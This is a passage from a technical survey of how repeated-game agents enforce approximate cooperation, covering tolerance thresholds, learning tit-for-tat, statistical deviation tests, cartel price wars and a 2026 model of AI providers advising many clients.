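In the Prisoner's Dilemma these two averages are 3 and 0, so λ = 0.05 puts the threshold at 2.85. A partner can then defect in 5% of rounds and the agent will still cooperate. On average, the agent loses 0.15 per round and the partner gains 0.1. No partner can gain more in the long run. Any mix of outcomes that gives the agent at least 2.85 gives the partner at most 3.1, and a partner that keeps the agent below the threshold permanently gets only 1. Allowing a 5% shortfall therefore amounts to a tolerance of 0.1 in the long-run average. It also limits the harm to the agent, which a tolerance on the partner's gain does not.

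Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about long-run averages. If the partner always cooperates, both the partner and the agent get the full cooperative average. If the partner holds the agent below the threshold, the partner gets no more than under mutual defection. Both results require that long-run averages do not depend on where the game starts. A partner can also end a punishment early by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

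For games of limited length, the agent's designer simulates many games and sets a separate threshold for each step. The formula uses a low percentile of the simulated results instead of the average reward under mutual cooperation, so that ordinary bad luck does not trigger punishment. The researchers used the 10th percentile and λ = 0.05 in Fishery, a game where two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and swim to the other side, where they mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone. The agents soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them and kept cooperating with cooperators.

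A comparison with amTFT in Pong shows where the method fails. In this version of the game, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so their combined total is highest if neither ever scores. In a "risky" variant, the other player has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same.

| Game | Method | Against itself | Against a defector | Partner's benefit from cooperating |
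|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Own rewards | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Own rewards | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler agent does slightly better on all three measures. In risky Pong, it may take a long time before a defection reduces its reward, and over 1,000 steps the partner did better by defecting. amTFT responds to an action's expected reward, so its partner still did better by cooperating. In a short game with rare, large losses, the partner's real deviation gain can therefore be far higher than one would expect from λ.

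### Agents that are still learning

These agents finish learning before they meet. Clifton and Riché look for a learning equilibrium between agents that go on learning while they interact, so that even an honest partner's policy keeps changing. Their method, learning tit-for-tat, has four parts:

- a welfare function, which scores outcomes for the players as a group (the experiments use the sum of rewards)
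- a cooperative policy, which the agent trains to maximise that score
- a punishment policy, which it trains to minimise the partner's reward
- a test of whether the partner is also learning to cooperate

Their June 2020 draft gives a theorem that applies when each agent can verify whether the other's actions come from the agreed algorithm. The agents divide time into blocks. If the partner followed the algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent spends the first M steps of the new block improving its cooperative policy and the remaining N steps using it. Otherwise, the agent spends M steps learning to punish and N steps punishing, then returns to cooperation.

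The punishment must last long enough to cancel what the partner gains before the agent has learned to punish. Suppose a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 by defecting once and, in the worst case, still gets 5 per round while the agent learns. If learning takes 100 rounds, the partner has gained 202 by the time the punishment takes hold. If the agent then holds it to 1, the partner loses 2 per round compared with cooperating, so the punishment must last 101 rounds. If the agent has learned imprecisely and the partner can still get 1.5, it loses only 1.5 per round, and the punishment must last 135 rounds. The state of the game when punishment begins also matters. A partner standing next to a coin will probably still collect it, so its average payoff over a short block may be far from the long-run average.

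The theorem therefore assumes that the agents' estimates improve fast enough, that the share of time spent learning shrinks toward zero, and that the partner's best reply to the punishment policy soon yields little more than the intended punishment payoff. It also assumes bounded rewards, a technical condition on how states are distributed, and uniform ergodicity, which means that the effect of the game's starting point fades at a steady rate. A game in which one mistake does permanent damage violates this last assumption, which Clifton and Riché consider unrealistic and perhaps the most important obstacle to applying the framework to real agents.

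The proof is also missing a condition, because it leaves out what a partner gains by defecting throughout a block before it is punished in the next one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and blocks of similar length, a partner that defects whenever the agent cooperates averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as by cooperating. If a lone defector got 5.5, it would average 3.25, more than by cooperating. Punishing for two blocks would bring the average down to 2.5, though one block would be enough with a tolerance of 0.25.

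### Testing whether a partner is cooperating

In the experiments, the agents see each other's actions but not the policies behind them. In the October 2020 version, by Clifton and Riché, the agent fits two models to its partner's actions. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the sum of rewards and estimates only how much it explores. The other is flexible enough to represent any behaviour. After each episode of 20 steps, the agent compares how well the two models fit, repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping), and ranks the results. It takes the result at quantile q and averages it over several episodes to reduce noise. If the average favours the flexible model, the agent concludes that the partner is defecting and punishes it for one episode.

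With q = 0.95, the agent punishes only if nearly all the resamples indicate defection, so a high q makes the test lenient. Unlike the tests that Capitaine and colleagues developed later, this one has no guaranteed error rate, and it was hard to tune. In the June draft, the test became unreliable when the model of the partner's policy was nearly deterministic. A partner that took a different but equally short path to a coin could also look like a defector.

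The researchers ran the October version in the Coin Game, which has the same rewards as Coins, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. In both games, two agents with q = 0.95 learned to cooperate fully. The agent effectively punished a selfish learner that took no account of the test, but its own payoffs were low too.

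Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter, which simulates the test, defects when it expects to get away with it, and otherwise cooperates. When it knew q, it eventually settled into cooperation. In practice an exploiter would have to guess q, so they ran the Prisoner's Dilemma for 4,000 steps with different pairings of agents. The table shows the second player's payoff per step against an agent with a given q. The second player is either the same agent or the best of three exploiters, each of which assumes a different value of q.

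| q of the first agent | Second player uses the same agent | Second player uses the best exploiter | Gain from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (strict) | −1.20 | −1.41 | −0.21 |
| 0.75 | −1.10 | −1.11 | −0.01 |
| 0.95 (lenient) | −1.11 | −0.98 | 0.13 |

The strict test deters all three exploiters, but two strict agents do worse together, presumably because they punish each other by mistake. The lenient test still lets an exploiter gain 0.13 per step, while the exploited agent loses 0.30. The middle setting looks best in this table, but the standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain.

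When the two owners choose their agents freely, the researchers found only one equilibrium, in which each owner randomizes between two agents. The first uses the lenient agent 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise. The second uses the strict agent 88% of the time and the most daring exploiter otherwise. Their average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, somewhat below the payoff from full cooperation.

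Exploitation did not last, and all combinations eventually reached mutual cooperation, with payoffs within 0.03 of −1. A gain of 0.13 per step over 4,000 steps totals 520. If cooperation holds from then on, the gain averages only 0.013 per step over 40,000 steps.

### Searching for an enforceable plan

A designer who controls all the agents' training can measure the best deviation before deploying them. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, look for the joint plan with the highest average score that is still an ε-equilibrium. Each agent has a goal written in a logical language, and its score is the probability of achieving that goal, so ε is also a probability. With ε = 0.05, deviating can raise an agent's chance of success by at most five percentage points.

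Their algorithm first trains a set of cooperative plans and ranks them by average score. It then checks them in order, starting with the best. For each agent in turn, it imagines that this agent departs from the plan and that all the others join forces to keep its score as low as possible. This is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and standard methods can solve it. The solution gives both the deviator's best achievable score and the punishment that holds it there. The algorithm accepts the plan if, for every agent,

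best score after deviating ≤ planned score + ε − margin

and adds the punishments to it. The margin covers errors in the algorithm's model of the game, which it estimates from simulations. With a probability that the designer can choose in advance, a plan that passes is an ε-equilibrium. The price of this caution is that the algorithm may reject a plan whose true deviation gain is within two margins of ε.

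In one example, four cars approach an intersection. The black car wants to cross before the green and orange cars, and the other three want to cross before the black car. The blue car must also stay a car's length ahead of green and orange. A plan in which every car but the black one succeeds would have the highest possible score. But the blue car has to leave a gap behind it, and the others can't stop the black car from moving into it, so the algorithm rejects this plan and finds one in which the black and blue cars succeed.

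Jothimurugan and colleagues compared their search with two other methods on five sets of goals for cars at an intersection. One method computes the best available equilibrium at each step, and the other has the agents learn independently. Each table cell gives the average score, followed by the largest gain that a separately trained deviator could find.

| Cars | Search with punishments | Step-by-step equilibrium | Independent learners |
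|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.51 |
| 4 (no spacing rule) | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.20 |
| 4 (the example above) | 0.49, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.00 | 0.23, 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.58, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 | no result in 24 hours |

Independent learners, trained in the ordinary way, could still gain 0.20 to 0.51 by defecting, far more than a small tolerance would allow. The step-by-step method found stable plans, but two of them had very low scores. It did best on the fourth set of goals, but only four of its ten runs there finished within 24 hours.

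The search may miss good plans because it considers only those its heuristics generate. Without the spacing rule, three of the four cars could succeed if the blue car waited in the intersection for the two behind it, but the search never tries this. The running time can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. The guarantee limits only the gain from the start of play, so the algorithm doesn't check whether the other agents would be willing to carry out the punishment.

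### Agents with different targets

All these methods assume that the agents agree on what counts as cooperation. Stastny and colleagues study what happens when they don't. In one of their games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent that maximises the sum of rewards aims for B, while one that also cares about equality may aim for S. The researchers call this a normative disagreement.

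A tolerance doesn't help here, because either outcome is already exactly enforceable without any punishment, since a player who departs from it alone gets nothing. The problem arises when one amTFT agent insists on B and the other on S. Each sees the other make a move that loses that player points, so the estimated gains are negative and their running sum never reaches any threshold. Neither agent punishes, and both get 0 for as long as the game lasts.

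Even well-designed agents could not do much better while each insists on its own target. If both targets are equilibria, a player who sticks to its own gets at most what it would have got by accepting the other's, since otherwise the other's target would not be an equilibrium. In this game, the first player gets at most 2 and the second at most 1. If the targets are only ε-equilibria, these limits rise by ε.

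In a more complicated game, disagreement can also look like defection. Stastny and colleagues modified the Coin Game so that one kind of coin requires both players to pick it up together and benefits one of them more. An agent that cares about equality lets the disadvantaged player take some other coins for itself. An amTFT agent that maximises the sum punishes some of these moves as defections. A higher threshold would prevent this but also let a real defector take just as much.

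The researchers' remedy is to give an agent several acceptable welfare functions. If the partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the modified Coin Game, the worst pairing had a first player that maximised the sum and a second that aimed for equality. It scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the best result by either standard. The score rose to 0.69 when the second player accepted both standards, and to 0.91 when the first player did. However, a flexible agent always ends up with the standard of an inflexible partner, so owners have a reason to make their agents inflexible.

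### Adaptive punishment in 2026

More recent methods adjust the punishment to its effect. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents can fine each other, but imposing a fine also reduces the punisher's own reward. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats an action as a defection if the network gives that action a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of possible actions, and it imposes larger fines for higher probabilities.

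The agent also tracks how often the other agent defects from period to period. If defections did not become less frequent in a period, the agent counts its punishments in that period as ineffective. It punishes the next defection with a probability of 1 minus the share of ineffective periods so far. The method has its own tolerance ε, which applies to how often the other agent defects. If defections are rarer than ε, the agent counts its punishments as successful and keeps fining the remaining defections.

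In a public goods game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit to a pool, which is then tripled and shared equally. A player gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it gains 0.4 by keeping the unit. If the other four each fine it more than 0.1 for keeping the unit, it does better by contributing. In simulations, a fine of 0.2 brought full cooperation only when imposing it cost no more than 0.4. With a fine of 0.3, the players cooperated fully at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Learning agents needed up to three times the fine that would remove the gain in theory, which leaves little room to reduce punishment by tolerating a small gain from defection. For their main comparison, Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7, or a total of 2.8 from four players, which is seven times the gain from defecting.

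They also tested the method in the Coin Game and three larger games. In the snowdrift game, any of four agents can clear snow, which takes 4 from its own reward and gives everyone 6. In the stag hunt, agents can hunt hares alone or cooperate to catch more valuable stags. In the foraging game, some of the twelve agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the others' berries. The table gives the group's total reward, not counting fines.

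| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Always punishes defections | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from recognising defections correctly. Adapting the probability of punishment changes the total by less than 0.2%, because agents trained together soon stop defecting, which leaves little to punish. Adapting it matters more against opponents that do not respond to punishment, because it saves the agent the cost of useless fines.

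This saving weakens the threat. Against an opponent that always defects, the probability of punishment falls towards zero, so the defector can outlast the fines and then keep nearly everything it gains, unless the agent also stops cooperating. The researchers tested fixed opponents and ordinary learners, but none designed to exploit the rule in this way. If amTFT's designer follows the suggestion to raise α after each punishment, amTFT instead punishes a persistent defector more and more heavily, which also lowers its own payoff.

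*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest recent successor to amTFT. The agent does not need to know its partner's rewards because it estimates them from what it would itself get in the partner's position. It adds this estimate to its own expected reward to learn a cooperative policy, and subtracts it to learn a hostile one. The method works only if both players have the same actions and the game has the same structure for each, although the payoffs may differ in size.

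To decide when to punish, the agent keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero, and switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps when the sum crosses a threshold. In amTFT the sum can become negative, so a partner that makes early mistakes that reduce its own reward can later gain more than H from a single defection while its discounted total stays within H. With a floor at zero, early losses do not offset later gains in this way. In tests on four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a stag hunt, Morri and colleagues found that one agent that switches policies this way can lead ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

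## 2026: punishing on statistical evidence

Several of the learning agents described above rely on thresholds that their designers tuned by trial and error, so nobody knows in advance how often the agents will punish an honest partner. Capitaine and colleagues address the case where players agree to randomise and see only each other's actions, using statistical tests whose error rates the players can limit beforehand.

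For example, two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 might agree that player 1 always cooperates, while player 2 defects at random in 20% of rounds. Player 1 then averages 2.4 and player 2 averages 3.4, and both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If player 2 secretly defects in 30% of rounds, it gains 0.2 per round and player 1 loses 0.3. No single defection proves a breach, because the agreement permits some defections. Grim trigger would not work, because it would end cooperation at the first permitted defection.

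Capitaine and colleagues compare this problem to anti-doping. Officials track an athlete's biological markers over time and impose sanctions once the record is too unlikely for a clean athlete.

### Test-then-punish

Each player follows the agreed probabilities, and after every round all players run the same test on each player's record. If any test indicates a deviation, everyone switches to Friedman's punishment and forever plays an equilibrium of the single round, which here is mutual defection. All players see the same actions, so they switch together.

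The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real deviation, and Capitaine and colleagues set a condition for each error. If everyone keeps to the agreement, the probability that the test ever rejects a given player must be at most γ/N, where N is the number of players, so the probability that anyone is wrongly punished over the whole infinite game is at most γ. The condition on missed deviations applies only to players whose behaviour is further than ε from the agreement. The average time the test takes to catch them must not exceed a finite limit, which is the same for all such deviations.

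The distance here is the total variation distance. For two actions, this is the change in the probability of either one, so defecting in 30% of rounds instead of 20% is a distance of 0.1. Capitaine and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so a player who stays within distance ε of the agreement can gain at most ε per round on average, even if nobody notices. In the example, dividing the payoffs by 5 turns player 2's gain of 0.2 into 0.04, which is below the limit of 0.1.

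The tolerance therefore determines which deviations the players need to punish. It does not soften the punishment, which is still permanent and falls on everyone, including the victims of the deviation. After a false alarm, it falls on players who have all been honest.

### How patient the players must be

Let ū be the highest payoff a player can get in any round, v its target payoff and u its payoff under punishment. Let τ be the longest expected detection time for any deviation beyond distance ε. The strategies form an (ε + γ)-equilibrium against the deviations considered if, for every player,

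δ^τ ≥ [ū − (1 − γ)v] / (ū − u)

A deviator gets at most ū per round before detection and u afterwards, so its average is at most ū − δ^τ(ū − u). Random variation in the detection time only makes deviating less attractive, because with discounting the deviator loses more from being detected a few rounds early than it gains from being detected the same number of rounds late. A player who keeps to the agreement gets at least (1 − γ)v, since a false alarm occurs with probability at most γ. The condition ensures that the deviator's average is no higher than this.

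Any deviation beyond distance ε is therefore unprofitable. The tolerance is needed for smaller deviations, which can raise a player's payoff to as much as v + ε, while false alarms may reduce an honest player's payoff to (1 − γ)v. A player can thus gain at most ε + γ by deviating.

If ū = 1, v = 0.6 and u = 0.2 (the payoffs 5, 3 and 1 divided by 5) and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is (1 − 0.57)/0.8, or about 0.54. Then δ must be at least 0.969 if detection takes 20 rounds on average, and at least 0.994 if it takes 100. When δ is the probability of another round, the expected game lengths at these thresholds are 33 and 162 rounds. With immediate detection and no false alarms, δ only has to reach the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. Slow detection therefore raises the required patience much more than a 5% risk of false alarms does.

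The condition is stricter than an (ε + γ)-equilibrium requires, because it doesn't let large deviations gain anything. If ε is also 0.05, an (ε + γ)-equilibrium would let large deviations gain up to 0.1 too. Allowing this would lower the right-hand side to 0.41, and with a detection time of 100 rounds, the expected game length would only need to be 113 rounds.

### A test that players can check after every round

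The first of the two tests that Capitaine and colleagues propose keeps a score for each player, starting at 1. After every round, the players multiply the score by

(estimated probability of the action taken) / (agreed probability of that action)

If the player has K actions to choose from and has taken the action n times in the t earlier rounds, the estimate is (n + 1)/(t + K). In the first round of the example, the estimate is 1/2 for both actions, so a defection by player 2 multiplies its score by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and cooperation multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If player 2 is honest, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.

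For an honest player, the average multiplier is also 1 in every later round, whatever the estimates are, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. Statisticians call such a score an e-process, and the test is "anytime-valid" because this limit holds however often the players check the score. With N players, the threshold is N/γ. In the example, only player 2 randomises, so a threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

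When a player deviates steadily, the estimates approach its true probabilities and the score eventually grows exponentially. How fast it grows depends on the size of the deviation. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit for any test that has a false-alarm probability of at most γ and is certain to catch the deviation eventually. On average it needs at least ln(1/γ)/D observations, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the actual behaviour is from the agreed behaviour. For a player who defects with probability q instead of the agreed p,

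D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The table applies this limit to player 2, with γ = 0.05. It also shows roughly how long the anytime-valid test takes if player 2 defects at exactly its average rate, and the δ that the patience condition then requires. Player 2's target payoff is 0.68, which lowers the right-hand side of that condition to 0.44.

| Actual defection rate | Distance from agreement | Gain per round before detection | Fewest rounds for any test | Rounds for the anytime-valid test | δ required |
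|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 29 | 45 | 0.982 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 106 | 195 | 0.996 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 406 | 850 | 0.999 |

Halving the deviation makes detection take about four times as long, so 1 − δ has to fall to about a quarter of its value. To enforce a tolerance one-tenth the size, players need to be about a hundred times as patient. A similar square-root relation holds for exact equilibria. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) give an upper bound on the strength of players' incentives in terms of patience, the precision of monitoring and the variance of payoffs. This bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ).

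Reducing false alarms adds much less detection time, because detection time depends on the logarithm of 1/γ. Cutting γ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the lower limit on detection time by only 77%.

Capitaine and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected detection time that covers every steady deviation beyond distance ε:

10 ln(1/γ)/ε² + C(1 + |ln w|)/ε⁵

Here w is the smallest probability that the agreement assigns to any action, and C is an unspecified constant. Halving ε makes the first term 4 times as large and the second 32 times as large. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the first term alone is about 3,000 rounds, compared with about 195 in the table, so a designer who relied on this guarantee would demand far more patience than the test needs in the example. The fifth power also seems avoidable, because Agrawal and colleagues cite a test for discrete distributions whose detection time grows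 only as (1/ε²) log log(1/ε), together with a proof that no test can improve on that rate.

### Players who change their behaviour

The guarantee for the anytime-valid test covers only steady deviations. A player can exploit the test by changing its behavior partway through, because the score reflects the whole record. If player 2 defects in every round from the start, its score passes 20 after three rounds. But if it first behaves honestly for 10,000 rounds, its score will typically have fallen to about 0.01, and it can then defect for about 200 rounds in a row before the test detects it.

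At δ = 0.982, which the table gives as sufficient for a tolerance of 0.2, these 200 defections would raise player 2's average payoff from that point on by about 0.30, more than the permitted ε + γ = 0.25. The gain comes so late that it adds almost nothing to the payoff discounted to the start of the game, but a player who has built up such a record can still take it. Capitaine and colleagues therefore prove only a Nash equilibrium for this test, not a subgame-perfect one.

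In the second test, the players check each batch of L rounds separately. At the end of a batch, they compare each player's action frequencies with the agreed probabilities. If the differences for any player add up to a set threshold or more, everyone switches to permanent punishment. Otherwise they discard that batch's record, so earlier honesty doesn't count in later batches.

This test works against arbitrary deviations. A player can still do slightly better within a batch by shifting its probabilities a little, or by making all its permitted defections at the start, when discounting reduces the gains least. Capitaine and colleagues show that neither method gains much if the threshold is low and the players discount little over one batch. They obtain an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, except after histories whose total probability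 at any given time is at most ε.

Capitaine and colleagues' formula requires very long batches, about 1.1 million rounds each for two players with two actions each and ε = 0.1. The players must be patient enough to care about the next batch, but more patient players also give more weight to the false alarm that must eventually come. The expected game length must therefore be between 180 and 360 million rounds. The proof uses loose bounds, so much shorter batches may work in practice.

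In a game that never ends, a false alarm is certain eventually because every batch carries some risk of one. The anytime-valid test avoids this by requiring stronger evidence the longer a player has been honest. In the numerical example, though, the risk per batch is below three in a billion, and the game is expected to last only a few hundred batches. Wrongful punishment therefore hardly affects payoffs, although it may still matter to players who care about fairness or dislike risk.

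### Price wars without cheating

Economists had studied punishment based on noisy signals long before. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. The firms restrict their output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. They then produce at the single-period equilibrium level for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

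A firm that produces more than its share earns more immediately but raises the risk of a price war. In equilibrium these two effects exactly balance for a small increase in output, so no firm has a reason to cheat. Price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough. The firms know that "no firm ever defects" and that low demand must have caused the low price, but they punish anyway because overproducing would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

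In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars help keep a cartel stable. Economists had tended to read them as a sign that the cartel kept collapsing, and some argued that regulators did not need to intervene in such industries. Green and Porter cite American rail freight in the 1880s as a likely example of their model. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and a price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year.

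The length of the price wars has a large effect on what the firms earn. Let F be the probability that a normal period triggers a price war, and let the war last T − 1 periods. The share of the cartel's extra profit that the firms keep is

(1 − δ) / [1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F]

With the rail-freight figures and a weekly δ of 0.999, the players keep 80%. If the same trigger set off a permanent price war, they would keep only 4%. The loss from permanent punishment is tolerable in test-then-punish because the players wait for much stronger evidence before they punish.

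The players can wait for evidence to build up only because they tolerate small gains from defecting. Green and Porter's equilibrium is exact, so even a tiny increase in output must raise the risk of punishment enough to make it unprofitable. Each period's price must therefore affect whether firms punish, and false alarms recur for as long as the cartel lasts. With a tolerance, players can keep the probability of ever punishing an honest player below γ.

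The firms in Green and Porter's model can also reduce the cost of false alarms by aiming for less than the full monopoly profit in normal periods, because rarer or shorter price wars are then enough. Green and Porter report a result by Porter that the most profitable arrangement of this kind generally gives up some monopoly profit in this way.

### Reviews and temporary punishment

The batch test also has a forerunner in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981), which considers an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. If the two interact for a long but finite time, there is an ε-equilibrium that gives each of them at least the cooperative payoff minus ε.

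*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) extended the analysis to infinite games with discounting. The employer pays a fixed wage for R periods and then checks whether the worker's successes have reached a quota, the number expected from the agreed effort minus a margin for bad luck. If the worker has fallen short, both revert to the single-period equilibrium for a limited time before a new review begins. The margin grows faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. Longer reviews therefore make an honest worker less likely to fail by bad luck and also reduce the slack allowed per period.

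A worker can stop making an effort until the review ends once they have met the quota or fallen too far behind to reach it. Radner allows for this by having the worker respond to the review as profitably as possible. The strategies then form an exact equilibrium, and if the players are patient enough, their payoffs are within ε of the target. Here ε limits how far payoffs fall short of the target, as in some versions of the folk theorem. To bring payoffs closer to the target, Radner suggests giving the worker a share of the proceeds above the quota and making the penalty longer the further the worker falls short of the quota.

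Temporary punishment would also suit the anytime-valid test. In the earlier example, if player 2 defects in 30% of rounds, it gains about 0.04 × 195 = 7.8 before detection. Each round of mutual defection then gives it 0.48 less than the target would, so 17 rounds of punishment cancel the gain if the players hardly discount future payoffs. Larger deviations need less punishment because the test detects them sooner, while cancelling the gain from defecting in 25% of rounds would take 36 rounds. Ignoring deviations smaller than 0.1 therefore shortens both detection and punishment.

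If the players reset the score to 1 after each punishment, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% each time, so honest players can expect at most about 0.05 false alarms over the whole game. Each punishment lasts 17 rounds, so they would lose less than one round of cooperation to false alarms on average. Under permanent punishment, they would face up to a 5% risk of losing cooperation for good. This calculation covers only steady deviations, and a player could still build up credit between punishments.

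### Punishing everyone in a large group

The anytime-valid test scales well to large groups. At γ = 0.05, going from 2 players to 1,000 raises the threshold from 40 to 20,000, which makes the minimum detection time only 2.7 times as long. But if one player deviates, all 1,000 lose cooperation.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, find that collective punishment is a poor way to sustain exact equilibria in large groups. They assume that chance affects each player's results independently. If the players can only reward or punish everyone together, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with the size of the group. This is because one player's behaviour rarely decides whether the group passes a test. The exception is a test that the group is extremely unlikely to fail, but then only an enormous punishment can deter anyone. The result does not rule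 out test-then-punish, because that is only an approximate equilibrium and leaves small or brief deviations undeterred.

When punishment targets individuals, patience and information need to grow only slightly faster than the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers, which monitors its members' sales and can fine those who break its rules or impound their syrup. A group can impose such penalties only if it can tell which member deviated.

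## 2026: punishing when a deviation cannot be traced to one AI provider

In test-then-punish, every player has its own record, so the others know whose behaviour they are testing. They lose this knowledge when a few AI models act through many clients. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies large language models that each advise many clients, which may be people or programs. The clients meet at random and do not know which model advised the others. If too many clients break an arrangement, the models can detect that one of them has deviated, but not which one.

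### Providers as players

Shaki and colleagues treat each model, or provider, as a single player that wants the highest total payoff for its clients. In every round, the clients play a huge number of copies of the same game. The game has several roles, such as buyer and seller, and each provider advises a known share of the clients in each role. After the round, a provider sees every action in the games its clients played. Because there are so many games, it can work out from these actions what share of all clients in each role took each action.

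A provider that advises both sides of a game has less reason to break an arrangement, because some of the clients it tells to defect would be exploiting its other clients. Suppose all clients cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. One provider can tell all its clients to defect, or only those in one role. With a tenth of the clients, the provider gains 1.6 per client per round from the more profitable option. The gain falls to 0.67 with a third of the clients, 0.25 with half, and zero with two-thirds or more. Two equal providers can therefore sustain cooperation without punishment at a tolerance of 0.25, while two independent players need a tolerance of 2.

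A large share can also leave a provider's clients worse off on average than its rival's. With these payoffs, a provider with 90% of the clients does best by telling them to cooperate, even in a single round, because they mostly meet each other. A rival with the other 10% tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients then average 2.7 and the small provider's 4.6. Shaki and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the larger provider's clients do worse on average once its share is large enough. If every provider advises only one role, the single-round equilibria are the same as those of the original game.

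### A folk theorem for AI providers

The main theorem, which is about repeated play, applies to any target payoffs that the providers can jointly produce and that give each provider more than its minmax payoff. For every ε and γ above 0, if δ is high enough, there are strategies that form an ε-equilibrium and bring each provider within γ of its target payoff.

Every such target is therefore ε-enforceable, up to a small error in the payoffs. The theorem limits only the gain from deviating as measured from the start of play, so it does not guarantee that the providers would want to carry out the punishments.

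### Three robbers and three suspects

Shaki and colleagues use a heist to illustrate the difficulty. Investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver, and each names one of the other two. If two name the third, the investigators convict that person, who gets a payoff of −2.1, while the other two get 1. If each is named once, all three go free and get 0. Each of three AI providers advises 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the other two.

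In the target outcome, planners name burglars, burglars name drivers and drivers name planners, so everyone goes free. The provider that advises most planners can do better by having its planners name drivers instead. Its planners then get 1 each, and the provider gains about 0.71 per round after subtracting what its own drivers lose.

If the other two providers knew who was responsible, they could punish it severely. Together they advise 90% of burglars and 90% of drivers, and could tell them all to name planners. At least 81% of the deviator's planners would then be convicted, so its payoff would be at most −1.01. Shaki and colleagues give a more cautious limit of −0.59 because they count only the 80% of each role that its main provider advises. Punishing everyone would be far weaker. A conviction lowers the three roles' combined payoff by only 0.1, so a shared punishment can reduce the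 three providers' combined payoff by at most 0.1 per round.

Suppose that 1% of burglars name the planner when they should name the driver. Every provider advises at least 10% of burglars, so any of them could be responsible. An innocent provider can rule itself out, but that still leaves two suspects. If there were only two providers, the innocent one would know that the other was responsible.

The size of a deviation identifies the provider responsible only if the deviation is large. A shift of more than 10% could come only from the provider that advises most burglars, but that provider can shift exactly 10% and gain about 0.09 per round without being identified. The other providers also cannot simply guess who deviated. The burglar and the driver gain whenever investigators convict a planner, so their providers would benefit from a false accusation.

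### Secret test moves

The solution is to inspect one provider at a time, in blocks of T rounds:

1. All providers follow an agreed schedule of instructions that yields the target payoffs. In each round, the provider under inspection also has a small probability p of making a secret test move. It picks an action for each role at random and tells all its clients in that role to take it.
2. At the end of the block, the providers check whether any action was ever more common than the inspected provider could have made it by itself. If so, someone else must have deviated. They clear the inspected provider and move on to the next.
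3. If not, they count the rounds in which the clients' behaviour differed from the schedule. If these make up more than a share 3p of the block, the others hold the inspected provider to its minmax payoff for K rounds and then inspect it again.
4. Otherwise, they start a new block with the same provider.

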